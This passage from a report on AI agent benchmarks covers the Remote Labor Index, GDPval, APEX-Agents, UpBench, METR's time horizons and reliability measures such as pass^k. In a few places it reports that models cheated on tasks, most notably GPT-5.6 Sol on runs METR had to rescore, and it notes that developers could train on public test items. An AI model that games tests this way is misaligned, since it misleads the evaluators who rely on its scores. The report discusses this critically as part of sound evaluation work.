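The harness also changed a lot. Each project now gets up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor if it needs one. A second agent criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety reports no score for an older model in the new harness, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better models. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of a difference between models because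 both ran in the same harness, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

An employer deciding what to automate may not care about this distinction, because the new harness is available too. It matters to anyone extrapolating the trend, because nobody can repeat many times the gain that came from raising the time limit from one hour to 24.

Scores on APEX-Agents have apparently risen even further. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% (±4.7 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. But the leaderboard now links to version 1.1 of the dataset, so the rise from 30% to 75.5% may partly reflect changes in the tasks or grading. A fair comparison would need an old model's score on the new version.

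Developers could also have trained on APEX-Agents' tasks, since they are public. Mercor has added new tasks to other public benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73.0% on the extended version, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. The new tasks may be harder, so the drops don't prove that either model was trained on the old ones. Still, adding them widened the gap between the two models from less than 1 point to about 25.

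GDPval's 74% is difficult to update. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs GDPval tasks itself, but its ratings aren't comparable with the 74% because they come from a model that compares AI outputs only with one another, not with professionals' work. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in June 2026, with a rating of 1890. The company also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

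OpenAI has also built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't inspect the test, so this result is OpenAI's claim about its own product.

### When a model does the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so test makers have tried to automate it. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grading model that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers still do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

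The Center for AI Safety had a worse result with its AI judge, which opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of earlier models' projects, as human evaluators had. But it then passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects (17.9%), while humans passed 15 (6.25%). Even if the judge's 43 passes included all 15 projects that humans passed, the other 28, or about two in three, were wrong.

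For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, the judge would have had to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which today's agents are still poor at using.

The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators (rank correlation 0.90), so it is good enough for choosing between two very different models, but not for estimating how many projects a company could hand over to AI. The rubric in APEX-Agents probably reduces this problem, because checking whether an answer contains a stated fact is much easier than judging an animation.

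### Counting projects and counting dollars

The automation rate counts a logo and a large architectural job equally. Prices in the Remote Labor Index go above $10,000, but the median is $200. A single $10,000 project makes up 0.4% of the set by number and about 7% by value. Mazeika and colleagues also define *dollars earned*, the total price of the projects that an agent completes successfully.

The two measures can differ widely. Fable 5's 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. Suppose the freelancers charged an average of $200 for those 38, a hypothetical figure that happens to equal the median price for the whole set.

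- By count, the automation rate is 38 / 240 = 15.8%.
- By value, it is (38 × $200) / $143,991 = $7,600 / $143,991 = 5.3%.

If the 38 projects had averaged $1,000 instead, the rate by value would be 26.4%. The July announcement gives only the rate by count, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5 succeeded mostly at cheap projects. Longer projects were no harder for the models, so the rate by value may be closer to 15.8% than to 5.3%, though longer projects don't always cost more.

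The denominator is also slightly uncertain. The paper gives an average price of $632.60, which would make 240 projects worth about $151,800, but the stated total of $143,991 implies an average of about $600. Using the higher total would lower the 5.3% only to 5.0%.

Even the rate by value doesn't show how much money a client would save. For that, the paper uses a measure called *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set if each project goes to the cheapest option that succeeds:

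autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If each of the 38 projects cost $200 from a freelancer and $150 from an AI, clients would save 38 × $50 = $1,900, or 1.3% of the total. (The $150 is Fable 5's budget limit, so its actual costs may have been lower.)

The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who didn't know in advance which projects would succeed might try the AI on all 240. At $150 each, the 202 failures would cost $30,300, and someone would have to check every result. Automation with a low success rate therefore saves money only if clients can predict which projects will work, or if attempts and checks are cheap.

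### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that all three tests give the agent one complete prompt and then grade whatever it produces. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they found that models did worse when given less context. Working out what the task is can be a large part of a job, and a complete prompt removes that part.

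The tests are also much less messy than real work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the agent needs. This is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often know little about a client's business, but much less so for employees. Even in APEX-Agents, the agent doesn't have to follow a company's policies or remember a manager's decisions from the previous month.

Web access could make GDPval scores drift up or down over time without any change in the models. More than half of the tasks depend on research, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks with links that no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier now that the period is over.

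Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached very high scores on these tests, professional work would change much as programming has, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare the tests to SWE-bench Verified, which covers only part of a programmer's job, so they don't equate a high score with automating a whole profession.

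OpenAI's claims for GDPval are fairly close to this. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching experts in output quality, and estimate that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result was poor. They see the test as an early indicator, since new technologies can take decades to spread through an economy.

The Center for AI Safety claims that the trend in its index "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". That is too strong for a test that excludes client contact and covers 23 of 64 categories, especially since the harness changed along with the models. But the Center also published three examples of Fable 5's work, including a ring design with crude prongs, and said that none would be acceptable as finished work.

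Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI is only one employer, and a research organisation may be unusually demanding, but the test shows that a model can lead a broad index and still produce work that a particular employer would not accept.

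### What UpBench and Agents' Last Exam add

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much human feedback helps AI agents complete 322 simple, fixed-price jobs, selected from work that clients had paid for on Upwork. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and an agent completes the job only if it meets every criterion they marked as critical or important. If it fails, it can try again after reading an expert's comments.

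| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |

After one round of comments, the agents succeeded at between 18% and 23% of the jobs they had failed. Scores on one-shot tests may therefore understate what these agents can do with a supervisor. Yi and colleagues calculate the job value at which the supervisor's time pays for itself by dividing the extra cost by the increase in the success rate. If an expert's comments cost $10 (an invented figure) and raise Claude's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, feedback is worth buying for jobs worth more than $10 / 0.115, or about $87.

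GPT-5 completed about 20% of UpBench's jobs alone but only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, although both tests draw mainly on Upwork. Knowing that a test uses real freelance work is therefore not enough to predict a score. UpBench's jobs are simpler, and its graders check stated criteria instead of comparing the result with a professional's work. The procedure in the UpBench paper also gives the agent those criteria along with the job, which a freelancer would not normally have.

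Claude completed 56% of the engineering and architecture jobs but only 21% of the administrative ones, even though those are mostly data entry and transcription. The agents had no web access, which may have hurt them on some jobs. The researchers work for Upwork, whose business depends on people hiring freelancers, so an independent team should try to replicate the finding that human help makes a large difference.

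Yi and colleagues plan to keep replacing old jobs with new ones. This makes it harder for developers to train on the jobs, but scores from different years will not be comparable unless some jobs stay the same or the team retests old models.

Agents' Last Exam (2026) consists of multi-step professional assignments, and one of its measures gives partial credit. That measure can distinguish an agent that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first. But a client may have no use for a report that is 80% finished, so partial credit is better for tracking progress than for estimating how much work AI can take over.

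Missing results also make the leaderboard's scores harder to compare. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If Fable had earned full marks on those nine, its average would have risen by 9(1 − *s*)/122, where *s* is its score on the other 113. That would erase Astra's lead only if *s* was below about 25%. The exclusions therefore probably don't explain the lead, but comparing both models on the same 113 tasks would be better.

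### Rules for choosing among these tests

1. **Choose by the finished product.** For a design studio, the Remote Labor Index is the most relevant of these tests, and for a law firm, APEX-Agents is. GDPval is better for a broad view of office documents. Averaging the three February scores would give 36%, which doesn't describe any kind of work.
2. **Read the exclusions before the score.** None of the three main tests includes dealing with a client, so none can support a claim about account managers or customer service. The four-field record from the earlier section is a quick way to find such limits.
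3. **Check how much room is left.** GDPval was already the closest of the three to saturation in February 2026. The Remote Labor Index has much more room, but on a test where nearly every agent fails, a few projects can change the ranking.
4. **Use human graders for levels.** An AI judge may be enough to rank models. Before relying on its pass rate, compare its decisions with people's on work by the newest models, because a judge that was accurate on older models can become far too generous.
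5. **Ask for an old model in the new setup.** If the harness, budget or task version has changed, one old model's score under the new conditions will show roughly how much of the gain came from the change.
6. **Ask which projects passed and what the failures cost.** A rate by count should come with a rate by value, the cost of all attempts and the time people spent checking them.
7. **Finish with a sample of your own work.** Take perhaps 30 past assignments, including some with vague instructions, and have staff grade the AI's results without knowing who produced them. For some of the assignments, add work by a second employee as a baseline, as METR did with human-written code.

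## Measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish alone

Scores of 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index can't be compared directly, because each depends on how hard that test's tasks are. METR tries to avoid this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and calls this the agent's 50% time horizon.

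### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, describes the method.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours.
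2. Time skilled people on them. METR hires contractors with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If it has no successful time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
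3. Run the agent on each task several times, typically six or eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the logarithm of human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty:

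P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), so the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

In December 2025, METR estimated from its older suite of 170 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a 50% chance of success and 1.39 at 80%. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings, so each halving of task length adds about 0.41 (1.39/3.42) to the log-odds.

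A one-hour task is 2.27 halvings below 289 minutes, so the log-odds of success are about 0.92, or a 71% chance. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings above 289 minutes, so the log-odds are about −0.70, or a 33% chance. The curve is quite shallow, so an agent with a horizon of nearly five hours would still fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer values from METR's data file, using the current suite and a corrected calculation. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

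| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

With these values, Opus 4.5's predicted success rate is 77% on one-hour tasks and 29% on 16-hour tasks. The choice of horizon also affects how models compare. In the table, Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so an employer who needs work to succeed most of the time would see hardly any difference between them.

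Even an 80% success rate is too low for much paid work, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The December curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, which probably reflects the curve's shape more than the model's ability.

### Common misreadings

A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, which measures its difficulty, and not to the time the agent spends working. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write and revise. An agent may also run all night without finishing something that would take a person ten minutes.

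METR does not count a long list of small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

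### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The strongest practical argument for time horizons is that they let researchers compare models released years apart. No single fixed test could be easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. Putting tasks from several tests on one time scale avoids this problem, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The time horizon is two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

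Hours are also easier to understand than points on an index. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. A manager who knows that a model has moved from one-hour to eight-hour programming tasks can at least picture the tasks, while few people could picture a rise from 140 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

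But a task can take a person a long time without being hard for a machine. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers the premise flawed. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect measure of difficulty. The link between the two may be even weaker outside software, since newer models did no worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index.

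Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how task difficulty relates to human completion time, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time still orders METR's tasks usefully over much of the range, but multiplying the horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

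The human times are uncertain too. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter than recorded, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest.

Leaving out people who failed creates the opposite bias, since a task that half the contractors failed is harder than the successful contractors' times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Every horizon would also shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than other qualified people by about as much as individuals differ from one another. The trend would hardly change,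 as long as this bias was the same for short and long tasks.

Comparing horizons from different organisations is also risky. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, but its human times are a language model's estimates for a median AI researcher working without AI help. METR let its contractors use AI on some of the longest tasks. A person with AI help finishes sooner, so the task counts as shorter and the tested model's horizon is lower.

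### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its program had used regularization, a common statistical technique, to penalize steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve through the same successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

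METR then checked how much its other choices mattered, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The oddest result came from very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

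Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to gave every model the same slope. This suggests METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on that slope.

METR also removed the 34 publicly available tasks, in case models had trained on them. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of task.

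Correcting for errors in the human times could lower the horizons of leading models by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Most of the alternative calculations it tried gave shorter 50% horizons than the published ones, though still within the published margins. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations, one that could often change the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

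### Running out of long tasks

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to find where the model's success rate falls to 50%, but few of its tasks are long enough. When METR introduced the current suite in January 2026, it doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31. It had measured human times for just five of those and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

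The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

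METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as passes gives the model credit for conduct an employer might not accept. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, and leaving them out changes the mix of tasks. Reports of a time horizon should include the rule for scoring these runs and the number of runs affected.

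On 20 November 2026, METR released results from a new task suite, which includes much longer tasks than the old one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on work relevant to AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

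This is the best available measure of how far the leading models have got, but the 40-hour figure is imprecise. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. Paying several experts to spend a week on each task would be very expensive, and some would fail or give up. With a threefold error, a two-day task could be recorded as taking six days.

METR has also tried measuring costs instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR's first test used a public contest whose goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR worked out from interviews and an AI estimate that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

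Six AI models then worked on an already well-optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This kind of measure counts partial progress and the cost of failed ideas, which a pass-or-fail test misses. But it has been tried on only one unusual task so far, and the human cost is a rough guess.

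### Messier work and other fields

METR designs its tasks to have clear instructions and results that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's account of how these tasks differ from real work. None involves coordinating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

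That goes too far, because completing longer software tasks is surely relevant to automating software work. But there is good evidence that the measured task lengths overstate what agents can do in ordinary jobs. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found, in the code reviews described earlier, that many changes that passed the tests were not ready to use.

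METR also repeated the measurement in fields other than software. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a ten-hour horizon in programming would have a 36-second horizon in a field three orders of magnitude behind. Anyone who quotes a horizon should therefore name the kind of work it covers.

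Data from OpenAI suggest that the gap is large even within software and research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

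If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the same arithmetic as before applied to the October rates gives a rough horizon of 2.2 hours at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is far outside the range of the data, but it matches one that Faisal reports from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam, an author and investor, puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and says that extrapolating from METR's chart gives values 41 and 33 times as high.

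Some of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to the project, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a task they consider a two-hour job might take a METR contractor much longer. Naam's comparison also uses horizons projected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds more uncertainty. The factor of 41 is therefore too uncertain to use as a correction, but METR's horizons clearly shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI agent.

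### MirrorCode and the advantage of an exact specification

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed together, includes long tasks without timing anyone for weeks. Task length is based on the size of the program that the agent has to recreate. The programs range from small to large, which leaves agents room to improve that METR's older suite lacked.

If Adamczewski's guess of several weeks for the 16,000-line program is right, AI systems have already completed a far longer task than any in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. But the agent can find out almost everything the new program should do by running the original. If the original converts dates, for example, the agent can enter 31 February and copy the error message. It can repeat this for thousands of inputs, and any difference between the two programs' outputs shows exactly what to fix. An engineer who writes a new program with no original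 to copy has to find out what users need, choose between conflicting requests and decide when the program is good enough.

Program size is also a loose measure of task length. A program with forty independent commands is long, but forty people could each write one, so in METR's terms it might be closer to forty short tasks. Since the original programs already exist, models may also have seen the source code of some of them in training. MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can carry out very large, exactly defined programming jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can carry out a project of the same size that starts with a vague request.

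### Why agency is hard to test

One of METR's longer tasks is writing software that matches incoming payments across currencies and time zones without recording any of them twice. The data list it at 23 hours 37 minutes of human work, and Marcus points out that its specification is 3,000 words long. In a real company, somebody would have to write that specification. They would ask the finance department which payments count as duplicates, discover that two managers disagree, and perhaps learn that the company plans to replace the system next year.

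The time horizon doesn't measure most of this work. The task states the goal, so the agent doesn't have to choose one or find out what anybody wants. It has no colleagues to persuade or consult, and it needs no knowledge of a particular workplace, such as which customer always pays late or why the last attempt failed. The time horizon does measure part of agency, since the agent has to choose its actions and recover from errors on the way to the goal.

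Test makers can't easily add vague requests and colleagues to their tasks. A vague request allows many defensible results, so a program can't grade them. Colleagues have to be played by people, who are expensive and inconsistent, or by AI models, which may be more patient and forthcoming than real colleagues. The time a human would need also becomes harder to define, because someone asked to "improve our billing" could reasonably stop after a day or a year.

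METR's November tests included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend yet.

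An organisation can use its own work to test how well an agent finds out what a client wants, which is one part of agency. It gives the agent each job twice, once with a full specification and once with only the client's original one-line request and an employee who knows the background, answers questions and volunteers nothing. The same people grade both sets of results without knowing which is which. If the agent succeeds on 14 of 20 jobs with the specification and 6 of 20 without it, the difference suggests how much it depends on someone else finding out what is wanted. Reading its questions would also show whether it failed to ask or asked and then ignored the answers.

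## Measuring whether an agent stays reliable and coherent

An agent with an average success rate of 80% might complete the same 80% of tasks every time, or it might fail any given task one time in five. The average also doesn't show whether the agent failed because it lost track of its goal, or whether it would do better on the next attempt. An employer needs to know about each of these problems separately because they have different remedies. If an agent succeeds only sometimes, checking its results can make up for that. An agent that drifts from its goal needs supervision while it works, and one that doesn't learn will need the same correction repeatedly.

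### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of repeated success comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service. *τ-bench* gives agents a company's policy document and tools for changing its records, while a language model plays the customer. In one task, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop allows only a return or an exchange on each order, so the agent has to work out how much each would save her ($54.04 or $41.64) and process the better one. A program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state. The customer's wording changes from run to run, so repeating a task shows whether the agent can handle the same request phrased differently.

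The measure is called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With six successes in eight runs, only 6 of the 56 possible groups of five contain no failure, so pass^5 is about 11%. Pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds, and for the same runs pass@5 is 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best one, while pass^k suits a company whose agent answers each customer once.

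If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, it will succeed in all five attempts on only 33% of tasks (0.8⁵). If it always completes 80% of tasks and never completes the rest, the figure is 80%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight attempts. The eight-attempt figure would have been 2% if its odds were the same on every task, and 61% if it always completed some tasks and never completed the others. The actual result lies between the two, so its odds varied between tasks, and it completed some tasks only some of the time.

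METR's software tasks seem to be closer to the perfect split, in which an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. He also cites an estimate that the 50% time horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 if the agent has to succeed in four runs out of four, so a five-hour horizon would become a little over two hours.

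### What an unreliable agent costs

Suppose a correct result is worth $50 and an error that nobody notices costs $400. An agent with success rate *p* is worth 50*p* − 400(1 − *p*) dollars per task. It breaks even at 400/450, or 88.9%, and earns $5 per task at 90% and $27.50 at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% makes the agent more than five times as valuable, even though the gain would look small on a leaderboard.

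At an 80% success rate, the same agent loses an average of $40 per task, and the remedy depends on how the failures are distributed. If the agent always fails the same fifth of the tasks, the company can identify them, give them to a person and earn $50 on each of the others. If it fails at random, sorting the tasks won't help and somebody has to check the results. A $10 check that caught every error would turn the $40 loss into a $30 gain, as long as discarding a bad result cost nothing. On these figures, checking everything is worthwhile until the agent's success rate reaches 97.5%.

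A less laborious option is to check only the results for which the agent reports low confidence, which works if its stated confidence separates good results from bad ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes how well confidence does this among twelve measures adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton team grouped the measures under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

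They tested 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Recent models stated more accurate levels of confidence on average. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse, so checking only the answers they were unsure about would not have worked well there.

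The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task scores 1 whether all five runs succeed or all five fail. If a new model succeeds in four of five runs on a task that the old model always failed, the score falls from 1 to 0.36, although most employers would prefer the new model. Consistency can therefore stay flat while an agent becomes more useful. Pass^k is a better guide because repeated failure scores 0.

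The overall score also includes whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. An auditor might care about that, but a client who receives a correct report usually won't. Still, Rabanser and colleagues make a good case that developers should publish repeated runs. Their results come from two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and do not cover models released in the second half of 2026.

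Reliability scores also depend on which tasks are used. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

### Why success falls on longer tasks

The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons might show how it fails. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model of failure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

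Setting this chance to 80% gives *t* = 0.32*h*. An agent with a five-hour horizon should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of just over four minutes.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit a constant failure rate, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratio was about 0.09 in the December 2025 figures (27 minutes to 289) and is about 0.17 in the newer ones, so the model does worse on short tasks than a constant rate would predict from its 50% horizon.

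Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

P(success) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an ordinary *k*, because its unusually low ratio had led him to expect a value closer to the human one. He suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

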